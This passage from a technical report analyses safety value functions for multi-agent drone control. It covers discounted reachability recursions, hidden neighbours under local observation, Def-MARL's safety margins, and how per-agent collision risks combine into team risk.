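The most direct way to learn V_i^h is to simulate a whole flight, record the largest h_i from each step onward, and train a neural network to predict it. These targets need neither the recursion nor a discount, and the max-decomposition holds for them exactly. But if the simulation ends while a drone is heading for a wall, the recorded values are too low. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on such targets for a humanoid robot, but only as a reference for judging other methods. To compute the targets, it assumed that a robot that is safe at the end of a run will remain safe. It also points out that full-run targets can vary a lot from run to run and are unavailable until the run is over.

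Temporal-difference learning avoids the wait by using the recursion. After each step, the program uses its current estimate for the next state to compute a target, max{h_i, V_i^h(next state)}, then moves its estimate for the present state slightly towards the target.

This can go wrong even for a drone that hovers forever with h_i = −0.10. Its state never changes, so the recursion is V = max{−0.10, V}. The correct solution is −0.10, but every larger number also satisfies the equation. If the network's initial estimate is +5, its training target is also +5, so training leaves the estimate there and the drone is wrongly classified as unsafe.

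To rule this out, the recursion has to be a contraction, meaning that applying its right-hand side to any two candidate functions shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size, for some γ below one. Repeated updates then lead to the same solution from any starting point. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that temporal-difference learning needs this property to guarantee convergence to the unique solution. Taking a maximum with h_i never widens a gap, but it may not narrow it. In the hovering example, the estimates +5 and +4 stay 1 apart.

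Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discounted recursion that solves this problem:

V_i(x) = (1 − γ) h_i(x) + γ max{h_i(x), V_i(x′)},

where x′ is the next state. Chen and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the run continues. With probability 1 − γ the run ends, and only the present violation counts. Since the next state's value is now multiplied by γ, the gap between two candidates shrinks at every update. For the hovering drone with γ = 0.99, an initial estimate of +5 comes within 0.05 of the correct −0.10 after about 460 full updates.

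### How discounting breaks the decomposition

The discounted recursion adds part of the present violation to part of a maximum, and a sum does not generally exchange with a maximum over agents. A small example with γ = 0.5 shows the effect. Agent A violates its constraint at step 1, and B never violates its own but starts exactly at its limit:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 and later | Discounted value at step 0 |
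|---|---|---|---|---|
| h_A | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| h_B | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Joint violation h | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

From step 2 onward, every discounted value is −1. A's value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × max{1, −1} = 1 at step 1 and 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × max{−1, 1} = 0 at step 0. B's value at step 0 is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × max{0, −1} = 0. The team's value is 1 at step 1 and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × max{0, 1} = 0.5 at step 0. At step 0, one step before A's violation, both agents' values therefore satisfy V_i ≤ 0, but the team's value is above 0.

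The joint calculation combines B's poor present with A's poor future, and neither agent's own calculation contains both. Since h is at least as large as each h_i at every step, the joint discounted value is at least as large as each agent's. Separate checks can therefore be more lenient than the joint check, but never stricter.

Even a single agent's discounted value can miss a future violation. Suppose an agent keeps a margin of m for n steps and then violates its constraint by c. Its discounted value is γ^n c − (1 − γ^n) m, which is positive only if γ^n is greater than m/(c + m). For a margin of 0.10, a violation of 0.02 and γ = 0.99, this gives at most 18 steps of warning, or about half a second in Zhang and colleagues' simulation.

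Even at γ = 0.99, the per-agent checks can pass when the joint check fails. Suppose agent A keeps a margin of 0.10 for 30 steps and then violates its wall constraint by 0.02, while agent B hovers with a margin of 0.01. The discounted values are −0.011 for A and −0.010 for B, so both pass, but the joint value is +0.012, which fails.

As γ approaches 1, all these values approach the undiscounted ones and the disagreement disappears, but so does the contraction that makes learning stable. Practitioners therefore often raise γ during training. Chen and colleagues raised it from 0.9 to 0.99 in the version of Fisac and colleagues' method that they used for comparison.

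### Discounts that keep the sign

Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, leave out the (1 − γ)h term. With the sign flipped, their recursion for the team's constraint is V = γ max{h, V′}, where V′ is the value of the next state. Its solution is

V(x^0) = max_{t≥0} γ^{t+1} h(x^t).

The same recursion can be used for each agent's own constraint. Violations at step t then have the same positive weight for every agent, so we can swap the two maxima as before and the max-decomposition still holds. Because the weight is positive, V is positive exactly when a violation lies ahead. Li and Azizan chose this form for simplicity and note that their training scheme also works with the other forms.

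The drawback is that V_i does not show how far a safe flight stays from a violation. If a drone stays at h_i = −0.10 forever, the weighted violations −0.10γ, −0.10γ², and so on rise towards zero, so V_i is 0. A drone that stays at −0.001 also gets 0. Every state from which the drone stays safe forever therefore has a value exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, and any positive error in a neural network's estimate causes a false alarm. A tolerance slightly above zero would prevent these alarms, but it could miss collisions far in the future, since a violation of 0.02 that is 100 steps away gives a value of only 0.007 at γ = 0.99.

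El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, give this kind of discount a stronger theoretical basis. A Bellman operator is the right-hand side of a recursion, here one that also optimises over actions. They work in continuous time and multiply a violation at time s by e^{−λs}, where λ is a discount rate. They prove that the operator is a contraction and that the recursion's only solution is the discounted value function from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, whose sign gives the correct answer. The proofs are for reaching a target, but El-Hajj and colleagues state that the same arguments cover avoidance. For a fixed policy and discrete time steps, their recursion becomes V = max{h, γV′}. Its values are Li and Azizan's divided by γ, so it too preserves the max-decomposition and loses the margin of safe flights.

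The table applies each recursion to agents A and B from the example with γ = 0.5. The last column gives the value for an agent that stays at −0.10 forever:

| Recursion | A | B | Joint | Always at −0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount: max{h, V′} | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.10 |
| Fisac and colleagues: (1 − γ)h + γ max{h, V′} | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.10 |
| Li and Azizan: γ max{h, V′} | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
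| El-Hajj and colleagues, in separate steps: max{h, γV′} | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

El-Hajj and colleagues' operator also checks for violations between updates. In their experiments, they updated the value over intervals of 0.1 seconds but checked the trajectory every 0.01 seconds. Checking only once per update can miss a collision. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, two drones flying past each other at full speed move 0.06 relative to each other in one step, and if their paths are 0.097 apart, their discs overlap for only 0.049 of that 0.06.

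In one of these experiments, a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer had to stay out of a circular area. A neural network trained with the new operator found nearly the same boundary between avoidable and unavoidable failure as a standard solver that uses no discount. However, the car has only three state variables, and there is no proof yet that training converges when a neural network represents the function. The contraction result covers only the operator, and fitting a network after each update may undo the contraction.

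Chen and colleagues' λ-Reachability separates stability from accuracy in another way. For each target, the program looks ahead a random number of steps n, averaging 1/(1 − λ), and takes the largest violation over those steps. (This λ is a probability, unrelated to El-Hajj and colleagues' discount rate.) With probability δ^n, it also includes its current estimate for the final state. The recursion is a contraction whenever δ is below one, and its solution approaches the undiscounted value as λ approaches one, so a designer can improve accuracy without raising δ. On simulated and real humanoid robots, the method gave more accurate safety boundaries and margins than the one-step discounted method.

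However, it doesn't preserve the max-decomposition when λ is below one, because it averages maxima over different look-ahead lengths. With λ = δ = 0.5, the example gives 0.5 for A and 0 for B, but 0.75 for the team.

### The discount in Def-MARL

Zhang and colleagues' definitions and recursion have no discount factor. Their training settings include γ = 0.99, but they don't explain how it enters the targets for V_i^h. They compute these targets with generalised advantage estimation, which takes a weighted average of estimates that look one step ahead, two steps ahead, and so on. The averaging alone doesn't conflict with the undiscounted recursion, because if the learned function is exact, every estimate equals the true value, and so does their average.

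Two other settings hint at the form of the discount. The jump of 0.5 on either side of zero puts every safe h_i at −0.5 or below, and in flight each drone aims for a learned value of −0.4 or below. If a drone stayed 0.20 from its neighbour for a whole simulated run of 128 steps, h_i would always be −0.60. With the recursion V = γ max{h, V′}, its value at the start would be −0.60 × 0.99^128, or about −0.17. This safe flight would miss the −0.4 target, so Def-MARL probably doesn't use that form.

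With Fisac and colleagues' form, the same drone would have a value of −0.60 and pass. If it were going to collide with an overlap of 0.02, its value would be above −0.4 up to 171 steps in advance, longer than the whole run. A drone that stayed 0.50 from its neighbour until shortly before the same collision would have up to 103 steps of warning, or about three seconds.

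## How much of its own future violation an agent can know from local observations

In flight, drone i has only its observation o_i, so it has to use V_i^h(o_i), in Zhang and colleagues' notation, instead of V_i^h(x). The two are equal only if all joint states that give drone i the same observation also give it the same largest future violation.

### Hidden drones

An agent's local observation does not always determine its constraint value. Suppose drone A hovers in open space and can detect anything within 0.5. In one joint state, no other drone is near. In another, drone B is 0.6 away and flying straight at A at full speed. A's observation is the same in both. If A holds its position and B brakes in a straight line as soon as it detects A, they collide, because B needs 0.5 to stop and the discs touch after 0.4. V_A^h is therefore positive in one state and negative in the other, so no function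 of o_A can equal it in both.

A hidden drone can also affect A's future violation without coming near A. Suppose B is in A's view and about to pass A at a safe distance, while C, which only B can detect, is on a collision course with B. If B swerves away from C and towards A, then A's future violation depends on C's position.

Relayed messages let an agent learn about more of the scene than it can observe directly. In Zhang and colleagues' settings for Def-MARL, the decision rules use two rounds of message passing, so they take in information from a neighbour's neighbours. The network for V_i^h uses only one round in all the drone tasks except CONNECTSPREAD, so a drone's next action can depend on relayed information that its own forecast of violations leaves out.

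The settings also include a recurrent layer, which helps by carrying forward a summary of earlier observations. That summary cannot include information about a drone that has never been in view.

### What the network learns instead

Zhang and colleagues train the network for V_i^h by minimising the squared difference between its output and a target computed from simulated flights. If several joint states share one observation, the network must give them all the same output, and the output with the smallest expected squared error is the average of their targets.

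Suppose that, among the training states that produce the same observation, the true value is −0.5 in 90% and +0.5 in 10%. The output with the lowest average squared error is 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.4. Its error is 0.09, compared with 0.10 for an output of −0.5 and 0.90 for +0.5. In flight, Def-MARL accepts an output of −0.4 or below, so the drone flies with a one in ten chance of a collision.

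The forecast of −0.4 is an average over hidden states, none of which has that value. It moves to +0.5 if the hidden drone comes into view and to −0.5 if the drone turns out not to be there. The exact V_i^h never rises during a flight, but a forecast from local observations can, even if the network has learned the average perfectly and every teammate is following its rule.

The average also depends on how often each hidden state occurred in training. If a drone trains in sparse traffic and then flies in dense traffic, the share of dangerous hidden states may rise from 10% to 30% while the forecast stays at −0.4.

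### The margins ν and ξ

Def-MARL has two margins against forecast errors. The first, ν, is the jump of 0.5 on either side of zero in h_i. With it, a drone that barely avoids a collision has a violation of −0.5, and one that barely touches has +0.5. Without the jump, both values would be close to zero, and a tiny error could change the sign.

The second margin, ξ, applies in flight. Each drone uses its forecast to choose a cost budget z, which bounds the team's future cost and is an extra input to the drone's decision rule. A larger budget generally leads to more cautious flying. The drone picks the smallest budget for which V_i^h(o_i, z) ≤ −ξ, where ξ lies between 0 and ν. Zhang and colleagues set ξ to 0.4.

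For a drone whose true value is either −0.5 (no collision) or +0.5 (collision), these margins limit the risk of a collision. If a share p of the hidden states leads to a collision, the average value is −0.5 + p, so the forecast passes when p ≤ 0.5 − ξ. That allows a risk of up to 50% at ξ = 0, 10% at ξ = 0.4 and none at ξ = 0.5.

The limit is looser if the drone has plenty of room in the hidden states that don't lead to a collision. Suppose its nearest neighbour would stay 0.5 away for the whole flight unless a hidden drone intervened. The value without a collision is then −0.9, the average is −0.9 + 1.4p, and the forecast passes for any p up to 36% at ξ = 0.4, or up to 29% at ξ = 0.5. The large margin in the states without a collision offsets the collision in the others, much as safe steps offset an unsafe one in an average over time.

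Zhang and colleagues tested four values of ξ on LINE, a task in which three drones spread out evenly between two landmarks. The safety rate is the share of drones that stay within their limits for the whole run. The third column converts it into a number of drones, assuming the paper's usual test of three training runs with 32 starting positions each, which makes 288 drone flights:

| ξ | Safety rate | Unsafe flights out of 288 | Team cost |
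|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 19 | 0.102 |
| 0.2 | 96.5% | 10 | 0.108 |
| 0.4 | 98.6% | 4 | 0.117 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0 | 0.127 |

Safety improves with every increase in ξ, and the team cost rises by about a quarter from the top row to the bottom. The rise in cost is less certain than the gain in safety, because the standard deviations (0.035 at ξ = 0 and 0.061 at ξ = 0.5) are larger than the total rise. There were no failures in 288 flights, but the true failure rate could still be around 1%.

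Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to errors in the learned V^h in general. Hidden drones, too little training and the limits of the network can all cause such errors. Repeating the test with a sensing radius that covers the whole arena would separate the first cause from the other two, because any failures that remained at ξ = 0 could not come from hidden drones.

### Obstacles too far away to matter

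An observation can leave out any part of the scene that cannot affect the forecast. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, prove a result of this kind for a single robot among fixed discs. With the sign flipped, the robot's violation h is minus its distance to the edge of the nearest disc. V*(x, τ) is the largest violation over the next τ seconds if the robot steers to keep that violation as small as possible.

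As it stands, V* can depend on obstacles at any distance. If the only disc in the scene is five metres away, then that disc determines the value. Jang and Xiao therefore cap the safety margin at some δ > 0, which means replacing h with max(h, −δ). They then show that if the robot's speed is at most v, discs farther away than vτ + δ have no effect on the value. The proof has four steps:

1. In τ seconds, the robot travels at most vτ.
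2. Its distance to the edge of a disc changes by no more than the distance it travels. A disc that starts farther away than vτ + δ therefore stays farther away than δ.
3. The violation from that disc alone is then below −δ throughout, and the cap raises it to −δ wherever exactly the disc is. Removing the disc changes nothing on any path the robot can take, so it doesn't change the value either.
4. The cap doesn't change which states are safe. Capping never reverses the order of two numbers, so capping h at every moment gives the same result as capping the final value, max(V*, −δ). Since −δ is negative, this is positive exactly when V* is.

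The robot therefore loses only information about how far a margin exceeds δ. Such a cap might also make Def-MARL's averages safer. In the example with a neighbour 0.5 away, capping the margin at 0.05 would lower the acceptable risk at ξ = 0.4 from 36% to 14%, because harmless cases could no longer add such large negative values to the average.

Jang and Xiao tested the idea on a simulated car that drives at a constant speed of 0.6 and can only steer. With a horizon of one second and a cap of 0.2, the car needs information about obstacles within a distance of 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. They trained a network on small scenes with up to six discs, then used it without retraining on scenes with 6.5 times the area and 36 discs. It classified 98.0% of the truly safe states in the larger scenes as safe. In the nine types of scene where at most six discs were in range at once, it never classified an unsafe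 state as safe (within the tolerance of the reference solution), and no test drive from a state it had classified as safe ended in a collision.

Part of this success comes from how they train the network. They make the predicted safe set as large as possible, with a penalty wherever the prediction violates an inequality that rules out false claims of safety. Any remaining error should then mostly be on the cautious side, whereas minimising a squared error would treat errors in both directions alike. When they trained the same network on the usual equation instead, it missed fewer safe states but produced some false claims of safety, and up to 0.14% of test drives ended in collisions.

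Crowding caused the few failures. The network accepts at most six discs, so when more are in range, the method merges some into larger discs that cover them. Merging is cautious in principle, but it can produce discs larger than any in training. In one cluttered scene, the network wrongly classified 784 grid points as safe, all near such discs. In scenes with eight discs, 2 of 48,000 test drives ended in collisions, though both started from states that were truly safe.

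Moving neighbours weaken the result in two ways. If both drones can move at speed v, the gap between them can shrink by 2vτ, so the relevant distance grows to 2vτ + δ. In Def-MARL's simulation, two drones flying towards each other along one axis close at a speed of up to 2, and their discs touch when the centres are 0.1 apart. Even with a negligible cap, a sensing radius of 0.5 covers all possible collisions for only (0.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.2 seconds, or six full steps. To cover a whole run of 3.84 seconds, the radius would have to be about 7.8, and the largest arena is 1.5 wide. (The speed limit applies to each axis separately, so drones on a diagonal can close even faster.)

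The other difficulty is that drones, unlike fixed discs, react to each other. The distance 2vτ + δ limits which drones can reach A, but a drone farther away can still divert one within that distance, as C did with B. A drone's position can affect a neighbour's action immediately, which can affect the next neighbour's action one step later, and so on. This influence can travel up to 0.5 per step, while a drone can move only 0.03 along an axis. Through five such links, the influence can cross the diagonal of the largest arena in 0.15 seconds.

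The four steps work again if A prepares for the worst its neighbours could do, whatever their decision rules. A then doesn't need to know why B might swerve, so C matters only if it can reach A itself. But A would have to keep clear of every drone that could turn towards it, which would make a narrow corridor very hard to share.

### Two drones that detect each other too late

An agent's sensing radius can be too short for it to avoid a collision, as well as too short to predict one. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) lists the sensing horizon among the factors that determine whether a robot can stay safe, along with its dynamics, its actuator limits and the motion of obstacles. Def-MARL's simulated drones illustrate why the sensing horizon matters.

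Suppose two of them fly head-on at full speed along one axis and first detect each other at a distance of 0.5. Both immediately brake as hard as they can and swerve to opposite sides. Each has a speed of 1 and can accelerate by up to 1 along each axis. After t seconds, the gap along their line of flight is 0.5 − 2t + t², and they have moved t² apart sideways:

| Time (seconds) | Gap along the line | Gap across the line | Distance |
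|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.09 | 0.328 | 0.008 | 0.328 |
| 0.18 | 0.172 | 0.032 | 0.175 |
| 0.27 | 0.033 | 0.073 | 0.080 |
| 0.30 | −0.010 | 0.090 | 0.091 |

The closest approach is 0.080, after about 0.27 seconds, so the discs overlap by 0.02. No other manoeuvre would prevent the overlap. Even with full braking, the gap along the line closes after 1 − √0.5 ≈ 0.293 seconds, and weaker braking would close it sooner. By then the drones can be at most 0.293² ≈ 0.086 apart sideways, which is less than the 0.1 needed to avoid overlap.

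In this example, V_i^h is positive before the drones detect each other, whatever decision rules they follow afterwards. A margin such as ξ can help only if it makes them fly more slowly before the encounter.

Slower drones can avoid the collision because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. If both drones fly at 0.9, the same manoeuvre keeps them just over 0.10 apart. This relies on them swerving to opposite sides, since swerving to the same side doesn't separate them at all. If they only brake, each travels v²/(2a) before it stops, where a is the braking acceleration, so the sensing radius R has to satisfy

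R ≥ 0.1 + v²/a.

At full speed this gives 1.1, more than twice the actual radius of R = 0.5. At that radius, braking alone is enough up to a speed of √0.4 ≈ 0.63. A reaction delay lowers that speed further, since drones at full speed get 0.06 closer with every step.

The sensing radius therefore limits how fast a drone can safely fly. If every drone always flies slowly enough to stop within the clear space it can detect, it can avoid whatever comes into view. V_i^h is then at most zero, regardless of which drones are hidden. The observation determines the sign of the drone's future margin, which the safety constraint depends on, but not the margin's size.

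Def-MARL has no explicit rule of this kind. Training may still teach the drones to slow down where they cannot see far enough, because flying fast there leads to collisions in simulation. Zhang and colleagues don't report the drones' speeds, but in six simulated tasks with three drones each, 97.9% to 99.0% of drones stayed within their limits, so unavoidable encounters must have been rare.

### Neighbours that come into view

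*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper largely by the same group, assumes that the sensing radius is large enough that a drone always has some action that keeps it safe once it has detected an obstacle. Even under this assumption, a safety function of local observations can jump when a neighbour comes into view, a problem the paper then addresses.

Their method gives each drone i a barrier function B_i, which takes the states of the drone and its neighbours as input. It doesn't forecast the rest of the flight. In this report's sign convention, the drones have to act so that

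dB_i/dt ≤ −αB_i for every drone i,

where α is a positive constant. While B_i is negative, it may rise, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. At zero it may not rise at all, so it never becomes positive. This argument breaks down if B_i can jump from −0.1 to +0.1 at the moment a neighbour appears.

Zhang and colleagues rule out such jumps with two conditions. When a neighbour is at the edge of the sensing range, neither its presence nor its small movements may change the value of B_i. A neighbour entering the range therefore has no influence at first, and its influence grows smoothly as it approaches. They prove that B_i changes smoothly over time under these conditions, even though the list of neighbours changes abruptly.

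The list also has to be long enough, so it has room for as many neighbours as can fit within the sensing range without a collision. While the team is safe, a neighbour can therefore join or leave the list only at the edge of the range, where it has no influence. Guo and colleagues' shorter lists lack this property.

Because B_i depends on a limited number of neighbours, a single function can serve teams of any size. *GCBF+* proves that a team that starts with every B_i at or below zero stays safe for as long as every drone's action satisfies the inequality, provided that having every B_i at or below zero rules out collisions. Adding drones only adds more copies of the same inequality.

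The theorem doesn't show that the trained networks meet its conditions. The function must allow suitable actions in every joint state and for every team size, but training can check only a sample of states with eight drones. The network also learned to make the entry of newcomers smooth without being forced to. The network gives each neighbour a weight, and in simulated flights Zhang and colleagues observed that this weight approached zero near the edge of the sensing range.

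The assumption about the sensing radius also matters here because the drones in the head-on example go directly from having no information about each other to an unavoidable collision. A function that changes smoothly cannot be safely negative just before this moment and correctly positive just after it.

The method scaled well for drones with simple dynamics. Zhang and colleagues trained it with eight drones and eight obstacles, and when they tested it with 1,024 drones and 128 obstacles, over 98% of the drones reached their goals without a collision. It did less well with more complicated dynamics. In crowded tests, more drones also failed to reach their goals, which they attribute to deadlocks that their simple goal-seeking controller cannot resolve.

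Looking ahead still matters during training, even though B_i is not a forecast. The training program labels a state as safe only if the drone avoids collisions throughout a simulation of the current decision rules over a set number of steps. The safety rate dropped with only four steps of look-ahead but varied little between 8 and 32.

### Training with three drones and flying with more

Def-MARL trains on whole teams, so its forecasts average over the drones that each observation leaves out. *MAD-PINN* (Tayal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this averaging by training on just three drones, each with full information about the other two. It trains a network to approximate the best value that the three can achieve together over the next 0.2 seconds. Like Def-MARL, it combines safety and cost in one value using a budget z. Training uses no recorded flights and penalises the network wherever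 its output fails to satisfy the differential equation that defines the value.

In a larger team, each drone picks two neighbours within its sensing radius of 0.5, treats the three as a complete team and works out its own action. It repeats this as its neighbours change. The same value function is therefore used whether the team has 3 drones or 300.

The errors now arise in flight, because the drone ignores all the others except its two neighbours. It also assumes that these two will cooperate in the best way for the group of three, but a neighbour may have picked two different drones and be following a different plan.

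The sensing radius doesn't rule out collisions here either. Tayal and colleagues allow speeds and accelerations of up to 4 along each axis. Two drones flying head-on at each other at full speed would need a distance of 0.1 + 4²/4 = 4.1 between them to stop by braking, but the arena is only 2 wide. With a sensing radius of 0.5, braking alone can prevent a head-on collision only if each drone is flying at about 1.3 or less. The method's good results therefore suggest that the drones usually flew much more slowly than the limits allow.

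Tayal and colleagues compared their method with Def-MARL trained on either 3 or 8 drones. They also included SafeMARL, which adds a safety filter to a learned policy, and MPPI, which plans by sampling many possible trajectories. They kept the arena the same size while adding drones. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of drones that avoided all collisions, and the second is the percentage of runs in which every drone did:

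| Method | 3 drones | 8 drones | 12 drones | 16 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD-PINN | 100 / 100 | 99.5 / 98 | 99.3 / 96 | 98.3 / 86 |
| Def-MARL, trained with 3 | 94 / 91 | 89.8 / 63 | 71 / 31 | 44.3 / 7 |
| Def-MARL, trained with 8 | 100 / 100 | 95.4 / 82 | 75.2 / 37 | 50.9 / 13 |
| SafeMARL | 100 / 100 | 99.8 / 99 | 99 / 96 | 97.5 / 90 |
| MPPI | 98 / 97 | 89.5 / 72 | 72.9 / 35 | 48.8 / 9 |

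SafeMARL was about as safe as MAD-PINN, and had slightly more collision-free runs with 16 drones, but its drones took much less efficient routes. Def-MARL's safety fell steeply as the arena became more crowded.

Def-MARL does much better when the density stays the same. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a policy trained with 8 drones kept 99.5% of drones safe in a team of 512 in a proportionally larger arena. A forecast that averages over hidden drones would show this pattern, since averages learned at one density are wrong at another. But the comparison doesn't prove that this is the cause, because the decision rules were also used in denser crowds than any in training, and Tayal and colleagues ran Def-MARL with much higher speed limits than its designers had used.

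MAD-PINN's large-team results come from an arena with 16 times the area of the small one. With 64 drones, there were no collisions in 20 runs. With 256 drones, the same density as 16 in the small arena, 96.25% of drones avoided collisions and 85% of runs had none. These figures imply that an average of 64 drones collided in each of the three failed runs. The same calculation for 16 drones in the small arena gives about two per failed run, as expected from isolated collisions. Either collisions spread through the large team, or Tayal and colleagues computed the two percentages differently.

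Because each drone can account for only two neighbours, its safety depends heavily on which two it picks. MAD-PINN ranks neighbours with a second learned function, which predicts how close a pair of drones will come to a collision even if both steer as well as they can. In the test with 12 drones, this ranking kept 99.3% of drones safe, compared with 83% when each drone picked its two nearest neighbours, which ignores closing speed, and 33% when it picked two at random.

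The pairwise function only selects the neighbours, and a drone could not safely use it to plan its flight. Jang and Xiao tried a similar shortcut with their simulated car. They computed an exact safety value for each obstacle separately and used the worst one. In every type of scene with more than one obstacle, this method classified some unsafe states as safe, because the car could avoid any one of the obstacles but no single manoeuvre avoided them all. In scenes with dead ends, 1.3% of test drives ended in a collision.

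## Per-agent risk and team risk when outcomes are random

The max-decomposition assumes that the joint state and joint policy determine the rest of the flight. This assumption fails when there are gusts of wind or noisy motors, and Zhang and colleagues note that Def-MARL does not account for disturbances. V_i^h then varies between flights from the same state, so a designer has to summarise it, for example by its mean or by the probability that it is positive. The team's mean is not simply the largest of the agents' means, and the same is true of the probability.

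### The mean of a maximum

Suppose two drones hover near opposite walls, and a gust comes from the left or the right with equal probability. Either way, it pushes one drone into its wall and the other away from its own. In some convenient unit, the largest violations are:

| Gust | V_A^h | V_B^h | V^h |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| From the right | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 | +1 |

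On each flight, V^h is still the larger of the two drones' values. But each drone's mean value is 0, so both drones pass a check that the mean is zero or below, even though the team has a violation on every flight.

The error always goes in this direction:

E[max_i V_i^h] ≥ max_i E[V_i^h].

The joint value is at least as large as each agent's value on every flight, so its mean is at least as large as each agent's mean. The joint mean equals an agent's mean only if that agent has the largest value, or ties for it, on every flight, apart from flights with probability zero.

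The gap can grow with the size of the team. Suppose the drones' values are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The largest individual mean is −0.05 for any number of drones, but the mean of the joint value is about −0.004 for ten drones and +0.017 for fifty.

This matters for learned functions because training with squared errors produces means. An average over hidden states can conceal one drone's risk, as shown in the section on local observations, and the problem is larger for a team. Suppose exactly one of ten drones crashes on every flight, and each is equally likely to crash. With Def-MARL's margins, each drone's value is −0.5 on 90% of flights and +0.5 on the rest, so its mean is −0.4. All ten drones pass the check at ξ = 0.4, even though the team never has a safe flight.

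One remedy is to replace negative values with zero before averaging, as with the costs in a CMDP. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control*, do this to make their constraint hold with probability one. A limit of zero on this mean also splits exactly into per-agent limits, because the team's violation has probability zero if and only if every agent's does. But such a limit may be impossible to meet. Lederer, Noorani and Krause (2025), in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems*, point out that unbounded noise generally makes it impossible to guarantee safety with certainty. They instead require the whole team to stay safe for K steps with probability at least 1 − δ.

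To enforce this, Lederer and colleagues replace the mean in their safety condition with an exponential risk operator. For a random violation V, it is

R_β[V] = (1/β) ln E[e^{βV}],

where β > 0 sets the aversion to risk. A small β gives nearly the mean, and a large β gives nearly the worst case. The operator also limits the error from splitting. Since e^{βV} for the largest violation is never more than the sum of the agents' terms, the team's value exceeds the largest agent's value by at most (ln N)/β. In the gust example with β = 5, each drone gets 0.86 and the team gets 1, so both drones now raise an alarm. Lederer and colleagues don't need this split, because they apply the operator to one function of the joint state and assume that every agent knows that state.

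### How individual risks combine

Let p_i be the probability that agent i violates its constraint at some point in a run. The team risk P is the probability that at least one agent does. It satisfies

max_i p_i ≤ P ≤ p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N.

The team fails whenever its riskiest agent fails, so the team's risk is at least that agent's risk. The upper limit, the sum of the agents' risks, is known as the union bound or Boole's inequality. It holds because the sum counts every failed run at least once, and more than once if several agents fail in it.

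When 50 agents each have a 1% risk of failure, the team risk depends on how often they fail together. If they all rely on one positioning signal and fail only when it drops out, they all fail in the same runs and the team risk is 1%. If they fail independently, the team risk is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. If the team picks one agent at random for a dangerous job on each run, and that agent fails half the time, each agent's risk is still 1%, but no two fail in the same run, so the team risk is 50%.

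| Agents at 1% each | Lowest team risk | Team risk if independent | Highest team risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 2.97% | 3% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 1% | 39.5% | 50% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% | 100% |

The individual risks alone therefore give little information about the risk for a large team. A designer also needs to know how often agents fail in the same run.

### Splitting a risk limit

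The union bound lets a designer enforce a team limit without that knowledge. To keep the team risk at or below Δ, the designer gives each agent a limit δ_i so that the limits add up to Δ or less, just as the shared power budget is divided. The team meets its limit if every agent meets its own. Ono (2012), in *Robust, Goal-directed Plan Execution with Bounded Risk*, calls this risk allocation and gives the example of two vehicles that split a 1% limit into 0.4% and 0.6%.

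Each limit then determines a safety margin. Suppose an agent's error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. To keep the risk of violating one constraint at one moment below 1%, the agent must plan to stay 2.33σ from the constraint boundary. If ten agents share the 1% equally, each needs a margin of 3.09σ, and with fifty agents each needs 3.54σ. The margin grows by only about half from one agent to fifty because the tails of a normal distribution are thin. With heavier tails, it would grow faster.

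How much the union bound overestimates team risk depends on how the failures overlap, as Ono explains. If no two agents fail in the same run, the bound is exact. If all N agents have equal limits and always fail together, the true team risk is Δ/N. If failures are independent and Δ is small, the overestimate is tiny. For example, ten agents at 0.1% each have a team risk of 0.996%, against a limit of 1%. In one of Ono's simulations with a limit of 5%, the true risk was 3.78%. An older method, which encloses the likely errors in an ellipsoid, was so cautious that the true risk was below 0.001%.

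The designer knows in advance that a collision between drones counts as a failure for each drone involved. If two drones have a 1% risk of hitting each other, their individual risks add up to 2%, but the team risk is 1%. If every violation is a collision between drones, at least two drones fail in each unsafe run, so the team risk is at most half the sum of the individual risks.

Calafiore (2026), in *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates*, uses data to find a tube that contains the whole trajectory of prediction errors with a chosen probability. Because this is one joint event, the method does not have to add up separate risks for each time step and constraint. The tube covers only one system, and a similar tube for a team would need data on all the agents' errors together.

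### Trading risk at a price

Splitting a team's risk limit equally among its agents is rarely best. In an example from Ono's thesis, a water tanker and a reconnaissance aircraft fight a forest fire with a combined risk limit of 0.1%. Both do better by flying low, but the tanker gains more, so it gets 0.08% and the reconnaissance aircraft gets 0.02%.

Williams and Ono (2010), in *Decentralized Chance-constrained Finite-horizon Optimal Control for Multi-agent Systems*, find such a split without planning every agent's route centrally. A central module sends the agents a price per unit of risk. Each agent plans its actions to minimise its cost plus the price of the risk it takes, then reports that risk to the module. The module raises the price if the total risk exceeds Δ and lowers it if the total is below Δ.

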